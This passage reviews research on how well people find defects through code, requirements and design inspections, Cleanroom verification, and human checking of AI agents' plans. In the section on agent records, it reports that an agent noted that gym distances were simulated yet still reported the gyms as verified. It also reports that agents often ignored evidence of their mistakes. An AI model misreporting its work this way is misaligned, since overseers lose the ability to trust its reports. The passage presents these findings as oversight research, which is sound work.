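### What a narrower focus costs

A reader who concentrates on some kinds of defects may miss more of the others. Laitenberger and colleagues worked out when a pair of readers benefits from this trade-off. Suppose a checklist reader has a 50 percent chance of finding any given defect. Two such readers working independently both miss it 25 percent of the time, so the pair finds 75 percent of the defects.

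Now give each reader a perspective that covers a different half of the defects. A reader finds a defect inside their own perspective with probability H and one outside it with probability L. Every defect is inside one reader's perspective and outside the other's, so the pair's chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − H)(1 − L) = H + L − HL.

The last three rows of the table use values of H and L from the researchers' simulations. The figures for one reader alone are averages of the two.

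| Reading method | Inside own focus (H) | Outside it (L) | One reader alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Perspectives, small loss outside focus | 80% | 46% | 63% | 89% |
| Perspectives, large loss outside focus | 80% | 12% | 46% | 82% |
| Perspectives, weak focus and large loss | 60% | 10% | 35% | 64% |

When H is 80 percent and L is 12 percent, a pair of readers does better with the perspectives than with the checklist, but each reader alone does worse. A team with only one reviewer would therefore do better with the checklist. In the bottom row, the two readers find the same defect only 6 percent of the time, yet the pair still does worse than with the checklist, so a low overlap between reviewers' reports doesn't necessarily mean they have divided the work well.

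*Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* describes experiments at the University of Strathclyde that compared a checklist with use-case reading and with a systematic method in which readers write a summary of what each routine does. The students who took part worked mainly alone, and those with the checklist found the most defects.

The checklist also suited its material better than the one at Bosch did. The researchers had based it on findings from two earlier experiments with similar code. Either difference could account for the result, as could the use of students instead of professionals. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) recommended that teams combine at least two reading techniques where practical.

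### Reviewers who aren't looking for security flaws

Guidance has the largest effects in experiments on vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. A program with a vulnerability can still do everything its ordinary users expect, so a reviewer who checks only whether the program works may miss the flaw.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of a program for managing employees' vacations. The instructions didn't mention security. One version allowed SQL injection, an attack in which someone types text that changes a command the program sends to its database. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so users could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative one.

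SQL injection is a textbook vulnerability, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65 percent) found it. Only 14 of 66 (21 percent) found the unchecked number. Both versions of the code also had an ordinary bug, which 52 percent of all reviewers found.

The researchers then revealed that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited people who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number, raising the totals to 81 and 32 percent. The other 60 never found the flaw. Some of the 20 who succeeded after the warning might have done so on a second reading without it.

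Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 experiment by having each person do only one review, with randomly assigned instructions. The 150 participants read 160 lines of website registration code. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
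|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Only one person found the password in the log without being told to look for security flaws, and that person worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about that kind of mistake. Others in the group said they had concentrated on things like readability and structure.

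Braz and colleagues reported that reviewers who knew to look for security flaws were eight times more likely to find one. That figure is an odds ratio; the average detection rate for the two flaws in the study rose about four and a half times, from 12 percent to 54 percent.

The checklists made no significant difference, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of 10 or even 20 points. But checklist users who missed the MD5 flaw gave lack of knowledge as the main reason, and a reminder to check the algorithm is of little use to someone who thinks MD5 is safe.

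Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when they know to look for them. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Edmundson and others, who hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done better partly because they were more willing to report a suspicion.

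These experiments provide little evidence about whether looking for security flaws makes people miss other defects. In the 2022 study, the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code. In the 2021 study, no participants reported the ordinary bug on the second look, but by then they had been asked to find a vulnerability and had little reason to mention anything else.

Other evidence suggests that directing reviewers' attention to one thing needn't make them miss much elsewhere. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites an experiment in which seeing an existing comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other types of defects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes another, in which people who reviewed a program's tests before the program found more defects in the tests and the same proportion in the program.

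### Defects spread across files

Some defects are hard to find because no single piece of code looks wrong. Suppose one file in the library program counts the day of borrowing as day 1, while the fee rule in another file counts it as day 0. Together, the two files charge borrowers a day early. Researchers call such a defect delocalised, because the information needed to recognise it is in more than one place.

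In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood had 47 students review object-oriented code without guidance. Object-oriented programs consist of many small units that call on one another, so the information needed to spot a defect is often spread across the code. The students missed more of these "delocalised" defects. On average, 51 percent of the students found each of the nine delocalised defects, compared with 76 percent for the other eleven. The two defects that nobody found were both delocalised.

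The researchers defined the delocalised category after seeing which defects the students had missed, so the gap may be exaggerated. But when they planted equal numbers of delocalised and other defects in a new experiment, the delocalised ones were again harder to find.

None of the reading methods ensures that a reviewer will notice a mismatch between routines. A checklist reader can answer every question about the fee rule correctly without opening the file that counts the days. A tester who traces the rule by hand may assume the wrong day count. Someone following a use case will see the mismatch only if the chosen task involves a return on the last permitted day. Checking every pair of routines soon becomes impractical, since 10 routines form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

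The reader also has to remember one piece of code while studying another. In an experiment reported in the 2021 literature review, reviewers with greater working memory capacity tended to find more of the delocalised defects. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), reviewing large changes or changes to several files often takes more working memory than reviewers have.

Dunsmore and colleagues tried to reduce this burden in their second experiment, with 64 students. Each student read one piece of code without guidance. For another piece, they followed instructions to start with the routines that depended least on the rest of the program and write a short summary of each, so they could consult the summary when another routine used that one. Instructions that tell readers what steps to take are called active guidance.

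Writing the summaries took students more time and didn't significantly increase the average number of defects they found. But each defect was found by at least one student who wrote summaries, while some were missed by everyone who read the same code without guidance. The method might therefore be more useful to a team than to a single reviewer, although the experiment didn't test teams.

Cooper (2010) argued in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections* that the same guidance can affect inspectors differently, and that effort spent on one concern can cause them to neglect others. Cooper suggested using active guidance selectively rather than in every review.

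### How far the effects have been repeated

Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities helped them find four different flaws across both experiments by Braz and co-workers, but the gains varied. The warning in 2021 added 16 points for SQL injection and 11 for the unchecked number. The instruction in 2022 added 43 points for the password in the log and 40 for MD5. In 2021, reviewers had already reviewed the code once before the warning, so the remaining flaws were probably the ones they found hardest.

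Perspective-based reading had an average advantage of 12 points across the three runs at Bosch, but that figure is for pairs of reviewers and a comparison with a generic checklist. The same researchers ran all three comparisons, and the vulnerability experiments also came from a single research group. Results comparing checklists with unguided reading conflict too much to support any general figure.

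## Reviewing requirements, designs and plans

Reviewers who are unsure what a program does can run it, but they can't run a requirements document or a design that sets out how a system's parts will work together. They have to notice what is missing, spot contradictions, and work out what would happen if developers followed the document exactly. Checking a plan is much the same job, so inspections of requirements and designs are the closest comparison with measured detection rates.

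Requirements reviewers also have less to check against. A code reader can compare the code with its specification, but a requirements document is the specification, so its readers rely on what they know about the customer and the subject. Someone reading a plan can usually check it against a stated goal, though that goal may be only a sentence long. Programmers in the Personal Software Process found roughly half to two thirds of the defects in their own designs, but they had the advantage of knowing what they had meant to write.

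### Unguided, checklist and scenario reading

In 1995 Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment in which 48 graduate students inspected requirements documents in teams of three. Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent and reported both sets of results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

Each team inspected two documents. One described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator and had 24 pages and 42 known defects. The other described a car's cruise control and had 31 pages and 26 known defects. The defects were either in the original documents or introduced accidentally when the researchers adapted the text, so the answer key contains only defects that the researchers noticed themselves.

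Team members read alone for up to two hours and then met for up to two more. Unguided readers had only a list of defect categories. Checklist readers had detailed questions, such as what the system should do if input arrives faster than it can process it. In scenario reading, each member followed a step-by-step procedure for one class of defect. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

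The table shows the average share of known defects that a team found.

| Reading method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Porter and Votta summed this up as an improvement from 35 to 51 percent for students and from 21 to 38 percent for professionals. The lower figure in each pair combines the unguided and checklist teams. Among the professionals, checklist teams found only about 16 percent and unguided teams found 25 percent, so combining them makes the scenarios' gain look larger than the 12 points or so over unguided teams alone. Each of the professionals' figures in the table is an average of only two inspections.

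Teams that started with scenarios had to use them for the second document too, because the researchers worried that the scenarios would influence any later unguided reading. The design therefore can't rule out that these teams were more able to begin with.

The procedures addressed only about half of the defects that the checklist covered. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) report in *Are the perspectives really different?* that the students who used the procedures still found about as many of the other defects as everyone else did. In this experiment, at least, a narrower focus didn't have the drawback that Laitenberger and colleagues had allowed for in their simulations.

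The professionals did worse than the students with every method. A likely reason is that the students were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each document was in a formal, tabular notation. Meetings didn't help the professionals either. In them, teams found an average of 5 percent of the known defects that no member had found alone, but left out about 7 percent that a member had already found.

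### Attempts to repeat the result

Three European universities repeated the experiment with the same two documents. Regnell and colleagues list the outcomes.

| Experiment | People | Did scenario readers find more? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland (the original) | 48 students | Yes |
| Lucent | 18 professionals | Yes |
| Bari | 30 students | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 students | Only in the cruise control document |
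| Linköping | 24 students | No |

Hayes combined the five experiments in a statistical analysis and found that their results were too different to treat as estimates of a single effect. Hayes suggested two explanations: the American participants may have known the notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars. The second explanation fits the Strathclyde result poorly, because the scenarios there helped only with the cruise control document.

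The notation is a more convincing explanation. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) described difficulties in using the American materials at Bari with people who had different skills. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) points out that the researchers at Bari and Linköping thought their students had too much to learn at once. A student who is still working out what a table means may get little from a procedure for finding mistakes in it.

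Checklists were no better than unguided reading wherever the five experiments compared the two. The evidence against checklists is stronger here than for code, where it is mixed.

### Reading from different perspectives

Other experiments had reviewers read requirements from the perspective of a user, a designer or a tester. Users wrote out typical tasks, designers sketched a design, and testers made up test cases. Each also answered questions about the document as they worked. The documents were in ordinary English, so notation was less of an obstacle.

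At NASA, 25 professionals tried this method. Working individually, they found more defects with it than with their usual method in documents about a cash machine and a parking garage, but not in NASA's own documents. A later experiment with 66 students found a benefit for people with little or moderate experience, but no significant benefit for the most experienced. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) cites a possible reason: experienced inspectors working in a familiar field sometimes ignore the procedure and go back to their habits.

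Regnell and colleagues tested whether people with different perspectives find different defects. Thirty students at Lund University each read either the cash machine document, which had 29 known defects, or the parking garage document, which had 30. Five students read each document from each perspective.

On average, a student found about 7 defects, just under a quarter of those in the document. The 15 readers of each document together found 24, or 83 percent of the total for the cash machine and 80 percent for the garage. In each document, 10 of those 24 defects were found by readers from all three perspectives. Some overlap is inevitable with five readers per perspective, but the researchers found no significant difference in which defects the perspectives uncovered. Their simulations suggested that the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small differences.

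If perspectives do help, it may be because they give readers something to do with the document, not because they divide up the defects. But the written procedure may not matter much either. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, gave 43 graduate students either detailed procedures or short checklists for a particular perspective. The two groups were about equally effective, and the students preferred the checklists.

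Fabbri and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with checklist reading in two experiments with Brazilian undergraduates. Perspective readers did better on one document both times. In the first experiment, which had 18 students, checklist readers found a higher share of the defects in the other. The Brazilian defect lists were longer than the Lund team's, with 37 defects for the cash machine document and 32 for the garage document. A reader who found 7 defects in the cash machine document would therefore have a detection rate of 19 percent in Brazil and 24 percent at Lund.

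Perspectives had a clearer advantage in an experiment on designs. Laitenberger and colleagues had 18 practitioners inspect designs in UML, a standard set of diagrams showing a program's parts and how they interact. Teams using perspectives found 58 percent of the defects on average, 41 percent more than teams using a checklist, which implies that the checklist teams found about 41 percent. The teams using perspectives also spent less than half as much time per defect. But this is one small experiment, and the results for requirements looked just as promising before others tried to repeat them.

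### Many teams on one document

*N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) proposed that several independent teams (N of them) inspect the same requirements document and combine their findings. *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) tested the idea with nine teams and a document containing planted defects. It confirmed that a single inspection found few of the defects and that performance varied between teams.

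In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi compared those results with their own experiments on shorter documents. Each team in the table had three students, and the single-team figures are averages.

| System described | Students | One team | All teams combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway traffic control | Final year | 35% | 78% (9 teams) |
| Costume shop (three experiments) | Final year | 39% | 83% (7 teams) |
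| Missile launcher | Final year | 36% | 76% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher | First year | 20% | 59% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop | First year | 23% | 62% (8 teams) |

The teams' findings overlapped only partly. In one of the costume shop experiments, seven teams looked for 18 planted defects in a two-page document. No defect was found by all seven, and fewer than half of the teams found most of them. All seven teams missed the same three defects.

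Those three matter more than the low overlap. If every defect in the railway document had been equally easy to find, with each team having an independent 35 percent chance of catching it, the nine teams would have found

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁹ = 98 percent.

Together, the nine teams found only 78 percent of the defects, because some were hard for every team to find. Each team had three people and six hours, so the nine teams used up to 162 person-hours of reading and meetings to find a little over twice as many defects as one team could find in 18.

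Kantorowitz and colleagues built a model around this. They assumed that a team has a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest defect, that this chance falls in a straight line to zero for harder ones, and that some defects lie beyond any number of teams. For final-year students, they put the share of defects within reach at about 80 percent. One team finds on average half of 90 percent of those:

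0.80 × 0.90 / 2 = 36 percent.

For first-year students, the limit was about 60 percent. These limits are approximate, since both groups slightly exceeded them in some experiments. Still, the model suggests that a manager who has already used several teams would gain more from adding a reviewer with different knowledge than another similar team.

The figures also depend on the planted defects being representative, because the researchers ignored anything else the teams reported. Extra time seemed to make little difference, since students who had 40 minutes for the costume shop document did about as well as those who had 20.

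### A ten-step plan

Suppose an AI agent proposes the following plan for moving the library's records to a new loan system over a weekend. The goal is to keep the record of every loan and return, and to charge nobody a fee they don't owe.

1. Tell staff and borrowers about the change.
2. Install the new system.
3. Back up the old system when the library closes on Saturday.
4. Copy the list of borrowers from the backup.
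5. Copy the catalogue from the backup.
6. Copy the current loans from the backup.
7. Assign each loan to a borrower by card number.
8. Check that the number of loans matches the backup.
9. Connect the desks and the return machine to the new system on Monday morning.
10. Delete the old system.

The missing step is to copy returns recorded after the backup into the new system before step 10. The return machine outside works all weekend and records returns in the old system until Monday. Without this step, the new system will charge people for books they have already returned.

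The wrong assumption is in step 7, which works only if a card number always belongs to the same person. This library reassigns cancelled card numbers to new members, so a new member could be charged for a former member's overdue book. The check in step 8 won't reveal either problem, because the number of loans in the new system will match the backup.

| Reading method | Missing step | Wrong assumption |
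|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Found if the reader happens to think of weekend returns | Found if the reader happens to know about reused numbers |
| Checklist | Found if a question covers changes made after the backup | Found if a question covers whether card numbers are unique |
| Scenario for missing functions | Found by following each kind of transaction through the weekend | Probably missed |
| Scenario for inconsistencies | Probably missed | Missed, because the steps agree with one another |
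| Borrower's perspective | Found by following someone who returns a book on Sunday | Found only if that borrower has a reused number |
| Tester's perspective | Found if a test includes a weekend return | Found if a test includes two people with the same number |

A reader who has never visited the library could still suspect the missing step, because step 9 mentions a return machine and implies that it stays connected to the old system until Monday. The reader only has to ask whether anyone can use the machine on Sunday. Nothing in the plan hints at the reused card numbers, so nine teams of outside reviewers could all approve step 7 if they asked nobody. To catch that problem, a reader has to know about the reused numbers already, or write down the assumption behind step 7 and ask a librarian whether it is true.

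### People checking machine-written plans

Recent studies of people who check the plans and actions of AI systems have mostly measured trust, time and overall accuracy. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked people to evaluate plans from a language model and from a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. The task used a formal planning language, in which each action has fixed conditions and effects. Explanations from the language model helped people judge the plans more accurately but hardly changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plan may have raised trust but did not make people's judgements significantly more accurate.

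Accuracy in judging whole plans differs from a detection rate. If 80 of 100 plans are correct, a reviewer who approves all 100 will be 80 percent accurate but catch none of the flawed ones.

In another experiment, people using an agent as an everyday assistant could take part in both planning and execution. *Plan-Then-Execute* reported that their involvement helped fix imperfect plans and wrong actions.

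*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that involving people in an agent's planning didn't bring their trust into line with how well the agent performed. The agent's initial plans were all clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, but it sometimes chose the wrong action or the wrong details even when following a good plan. For most of the tasks, accuracy was best when people also took part in the execution, so approving the plan beforehand wasn't a substitute for checking the work.

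People who check an agent's work during execution can also miss errors. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and what it had done, which someone who read only the list would have missed. Participants failed to identify an error in five trials. In three of those, which used a cooking game, they noticed that the result was wrong but not where the error had started. They had seen the agent continue after its first mistake and expected it to correct itself.

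*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had important effects. A new display reduced the time they spent finding errors, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes in a review of this research. Interviews and observations of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggested that they often stopped overseeing an agent effectively without realising it.

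None of these results shows what share of a plan's flaws people caught, and no one seems to have published a detection rate yet for people reading a machine-written plan before an agent carries it out. Measuring that rate would require giving reviewers plans with known flaws, including missing steps and false assumptions, mixed with sound plans to measure false alarms.

An agent's record of its work may help a reviewer catch mistakes early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents failed a long task after making a mistake. In 68 runs, or 72 percent, the record contained evidence against the mistake before its effects became visible. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. In the other 28 percent of runs, a reader would have needed information from outside the record to catch the mistake in time. The agents acted on the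 evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one wrote that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. The study didn't measure how often a human reader would have noticed the evidence.

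## Cleanroom development: verifying code by human reasoning

In Cleanroom development, programmers agree not to run their code, which puts them in the same position as people reviewing a plan, who can't run it first. A team reasons about each piece of code until every member agrees that it is correct, and only after that can a separate group run it. Harlan Mills devised the method at IBM in the early 1980s. He named it after the dust-free rooms where manufacturers make computer chips, because the aim is to keep defects out rather than remove them later.

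### From specification to code

*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) treats a program as a mathematical function, which gives one result for each possible input. The specification also describes a function, so verifying the program means showing that the two functions match. A program computes only one function, even though it can take an enormous number of paths depending on its input.

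Programmers turn the specification into code by stepwise refinement. They split the specified function into smaller ones, write down exactly what each should do, and repeat this until each piece is a few lines of code. Stepwise abstraction, the reading method that Basili and Selby tested, works in the opposite direction.

Every split uses one of a few structures. A sequence does one thing after another, a choice does one of two things depending on a condition, and a loop repeats something while a condition holds. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* lists the correctness questions that reviewers ask about each structure: one for a sequence, two for a choice and three for a loop. The team answers them aloud in a meeting and must all agree on each answer. Most questions take a few seconds. For software that lives depend on, the team can also write out the proofs.

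### The questions in a small program

Suppose the library charges 10 cents for each day after the 14th. This program adds up what a borrower owes for a list of returned books. The lines that start with # state what the code below them should do.

```
# Set total to the sum of the fees for all loans in the list
total = 0
fee = 0
# Add the fees for the remaining loans to total
while the list is not empty:
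    # Take the next loan off the list and add its fee to total
    remove the next loan and set days to its length
    # Set fee to 10 cents for each day after the 14th, or 0 if none
    if days > 14:
        fee = 10 * (days - 14)
    total = total + fee
```

| Structure | Correctness question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program (sequence) | Does setting total and fee to 0, then adding the fees for all the loans, give the right total? | Yes |
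| Loop | Does it always end? | Yes, because each pass removes a loan |
| Loop | If loans remain, does one pass, followed by adding the fees for the rest, add all the remaining fees? | Yes |
| Loop | If no loans remain, is it right to do nothing? | Yes, because there are no fees to add |
| One pass (sequence) | Does removing a loan, setting its fee and adding that to total do what the pass should? | Yes |
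| Choice | If the loan was longer than 14 days, does the code set the right fee? | Yes |
| Choice | If it wasn't, does doing nothing set fee to 0? | No |

The last answer reveals a defect. When a book comes back on time, the program leaves fee at its value from the previous loan, so a 17-day loan followed by a 5-day loan costs 60 cents instead of 30. The programmer forgot a line that sets fee to 0 for loans of 14 days or less.

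A tester who tried one loan at a time would miss this, because fee starts at 0. A list with the 5-day loan first would also give the right total.

The reviewers answer each question assuming that the smaller pieces do what their comments describe, and then check those pieces separately. There are seven questions, however long the list is. The method depends on precise comments. If the comment above the choice had been "work out the fee", a reviewer might have accepted the code.

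Linger points out that an error survives only if every member of the team gets the same question wrong. If four people each had an independent 20 percent chance of overlooking an error, all four would overlook it about once in 600 reviews. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to find, as happened when many teams read the same requirements document. In a meeting, someone who has just heard three colleagues agree may also stop looking.

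### Testing by a separate group

The testers estimate how long the software will run before it fails, so they choose tests at random in proportion to expected use. In one of Linger's examples, users are expected to choose "update" 32 percent of the time, "delete" 14 percent, "query" 46 percent and "print" 8 percent. The tester draws a random number from 0 to 99 to pick each command. Anything from 0 to 31 means "update", 32 to 45 means "delete", and so on.

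Developers correct the failures that the testers report, so the software changes during testing. Mills and colleagues allow for this by modelling the average time to failure after c corrections as

M × Rᶜ,

where M is the average time at the start and R is the factor by which each correction improves it. If the software initially runs for 10 hours between failures and each correction improves that by 20 percent, it will run for about 62 hours after ten corrections.

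They measured failures rather than errors because some errors cause failures much more often than others. In IBM's released products, more than half of the errors each caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years of use. Developers could remove over 60 percent of the errors and still reduce failures by less than 3 percent.

### The experiment at Maryland

*Cleanroom software development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) compared Cleanroom with ordinary development in a software course at the University of Maryland. Ten student teams used Cleanroom in 1982, and five control teams took the course in 1983. Most teams had three members, and the students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience. Each team had six weeks to write an email system from the same requirements, and the finished programs had about 800 to 2,300 lines.

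The Cleanroom teams could check their code for syntax errors but couldn't run it, so they relied on code reading, walk-throughs and inspections. The control teams could run and debug their programs as well as review them. Both groups submitted several versions to Selby, who tested them and reported any failures. He chose the tests at random, weighted by how often 11 experienced users said they used each function of a similar system.

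At the end, the researchers rated how completely each system provided 16 required functions and ran 50 tests on it. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large in Cleanroom's favour if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Average result | Cleanroom | Control | p-value, all teams | p-value without the one-person team |
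|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Tests passed, ignoring repeats of a failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Tests passed, counting repeats | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |

The Cleanroom teams did better on all three measures, but no difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. One control team was a single, very experienced programmer who did poorly. If that programmer's system is excluded, the evidence for Cleanroom is weak.

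The classes were also held in different years. Selby and colleagues thought any bias would favour the control teams, who learned modular design earlier in the course and had an instructor teaching it for the second time. But Selby would have known which method each team had used, and the completeness ratings depended partly on judgement.

The experiment can't provide a detection rate for the reviews, because the final systems also included corrections made after Selby's earlier tests. But it does suggest that small teams can produce working software without running it themselves. Six of the ten Cleanroom teams delivered at least 91 percent of the required functions. All ten made every delivery they had planned, compared with two of the five control teams.

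Teams that thought they had reviewed their code effectively tended to pass more tests. Among the Cleanroom teams, the correlation was 0.74. However, the teams rated their reviews after the project, when Selby had already told them about many of their failures.

Mills and colleagues cited the experiment as a sign that Cleanroom improves both quality and productivity. But Selby and colleagues didn't record how much effort the teams spent, so the experiment is poor evidence about productivity.

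### NASA's projects

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried Cleanroom on part of the ground software for a research satellite. *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* (Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues, 1990) describes the project, which produced about 31,000 lines of Fortran. The developers worked on personal computers and had no access to the mainframe that ran the software. Two colleagues separately read each piece of code, usually in two or three rounds, until they found nothing more to correct.

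| Activity | Faults found | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews (estimated from a sample) | 542 | 32% |
| Code reading | 883 | 53% |
| Compilation | 74 | 4.5% |
| Testing | 175 | 10.5% |

Code reading found 883 of 1,132 faults, or 78 percent, assuming that the faults found in compilation and testing were all present when the readers went through the code. This figure combines the results of two readers over repeated rounds. It leaves out any faults found from acceptance testing onward, so the true rate was probably lower.

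The overlap between the readers gives another estimate of their detection rates. Both readers found only 28.5 percent of the faults that either found. If each found the same number, capture-recapture puts the total number of faults at about 1.45 times the number the pair found. The pair would then have detected about 69 percent of the faults, and each reader about 44 percent. These figures are rough because capture-recapture is unreliable with two readers, but they suggest that the second reader was well worth having.

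Testing found 3.3 errors per thousand lines, compared with about 6 on the laboratory's usual projects. The difference may have been larger, because the usual figure leaves out errors that programmers find when they test their own code. The developers also produced 4.9 lines per hour, up from the usual 2.9. But this was one project with one team, and an observer from the University of Maryland spent 10 to 15 hours a week there helping to apply the method. Linger also puts the error rate for the same project at 4.5 rather than 3.3.

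NASA followed it with projects of about 20,000 and 150,000 lines. Linger reports a combined rate of 4.2 errors per thousand lines. The laboratory considered the smaller project very successful and the larger one, done by a contractor, less so. It couldn't tell whether this was because of the project's size or because the contractor's team lacked training and motivation.

### IBM's error counts

IBM's figures come from its own reports, without control groups. Linger lists projects, mostly from IBM, that total more than half a million lines. Testing found between 0 and 5.1 errors per thousand lines, with an average of 3.3. It found no errors in two of the projects, but these had only 1,820 and about 600 lines. Several of the others used only parts of the method.

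Linger compares the average with 30 to 50 errors per thousand lines in ordinary code before its programmers test it. That tenfold difference isn't a detection rate. The reviews found 90 percent of the errors if Cleanroom code started with 33 per thousand lines, but 67 percent if careful design had already reduced the number to 10.

The way Cleanroom groups test also makes their error counts look low. Tests based on typical use tend to find the errors that cause frequent failures. Errors that would cause a failure once in a thousand years go uncounted, although a tester trying to run every line might have found some of them. These missed errors matter less for reliability than for comparing error counts.

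Mills and colleagues report that on three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines, developers found more than 90 percent of all known defects before anyone ran the code, compared with the usual 60 percent. The 90 percent figure includes defects found during design, and the total number of known defects depends on the same kind of testing.

Their most useful comparison comes from an early project in which developers verified about half of the software and debugged the rest in the usual way. The verified half had a quarter of the errors, about a third as many as the debugged half, and corrections to it took about a fifth as long. This at least compares code from the same project, but Mills and colleagues don't explain how the developers chose which parts to verify, and the developers may have chosen the easier ones.

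### Objections to the method

Beizer (1997), in *Cleanroom process model*, called Cleanroom's favourable publicity unwarranted and complained that almost nobody had published criticism of the method. The University of Washington's *Counterclaims [Beizer]*, a summary for students, lists several of his questions: whether the comparisons with other methods were fair, why programmers shouldn't test their own code, and why anyone should trust the reliability estimates so much.

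Linger argued in 1993 that a test checks one path through a piece of code, while the correctness questions cover every path. This is a good reason to verify code, but it doesn't justify forbidding tests afterwards, because tests would catch some of the mistakes reviewers make when they answer the questions.

A better argument for the ban is that it changes how people review. The control teams at Maryland estimated that they had spent 39 percent of their checking time on reviews and the rest on testing. At NASA, developers who couldn't run their code spent 52 percent of their coding effort reading it, compared with about a seventh on the laboratory's usual projects. If people read more carefully when they can't rely on testing, the ban might help teams find more defects than it causes them to miss. To find out, researchers would need to compare teams working under the ban with teams that verify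 their code fully and then test it themselves.

The reliability estimates depend on knowing how people will use the software. NASA's testers tried to work this out by watching operators, but they abandoned many of the tests they generated because the tests were so similar. Linger suggested separately testing functions that are rarely used but critical, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. Separate testing wouldn't help much against an attacker, who looks for inputs that ordinary users never enter.

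The choice of projects is also a weakness, because most reports of success came from the people who developed the method, as the University of St Andrews' *Cleanroom experience* notes. The NASA project partly addresses this, because NASA's own staff wrote the software, though two IBM Cleanroom experts helped train them.

It is also unclear which part of the method worked. The NASA developers read the code from top to bottom instead of using stepwise abstraction, because they were used to reading that way and had no time to learn another. They also designed the software more carefully, agreed on a strict common style and read one another's work much more than usual. Any of these changes could have lowered the error rate, so the project isn't evidence for mathematical verification in particular.

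### Why the method spread little

Unlike formal inspections, Cleanroom did not become common. The University of Washington's *Claims*, from the same teaching material, counts only about 20 to 30 Cleanroom systems, all under 500,000 lines. According to the University of St Andrews, Cleanroom attracted considerable interest in the late 1990s, but there have been no recent reports of its use.

Cleanroom requires a lot from an organisation. On one IBM product, the specification text was about four times as long as the design text. At NASA, training took 4 percent of the total hours on the first Cleanroom project. The University of St Andrews doubts whether the method would transfer to companies with less skilled or less committed engineers.

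Programmers also like to see their programs run. At Maryland, 24 of 28 Cleanroom students missed running their programs at least somewhat, though most were willing to use the method again on at least some projects. Computers became cheap enough during those years for programmers to test a change within seconds, which made it harder to persuade them to reason about it in a meeting instead.

### When a computer checks the proof

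Mills and colleagues thought that automatic verification might become practical one day, but saw no reason to wait for it. Language models have now removed much of the work that made it impractical. A model can write a program and a formal proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker, which is a separate piece of software, accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Programmers use languages such as Lean and Dafny for this.

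With the fee program, the model would have to prove that doing nothing sets fee to 0 when a book comes back on time. That is false, so the checker would reject the program until the model added the missing line. Reviewers wouldn't need to trust the model or follow its proof, but they would still have to read the specification and any assumptions the proof makes about other software.

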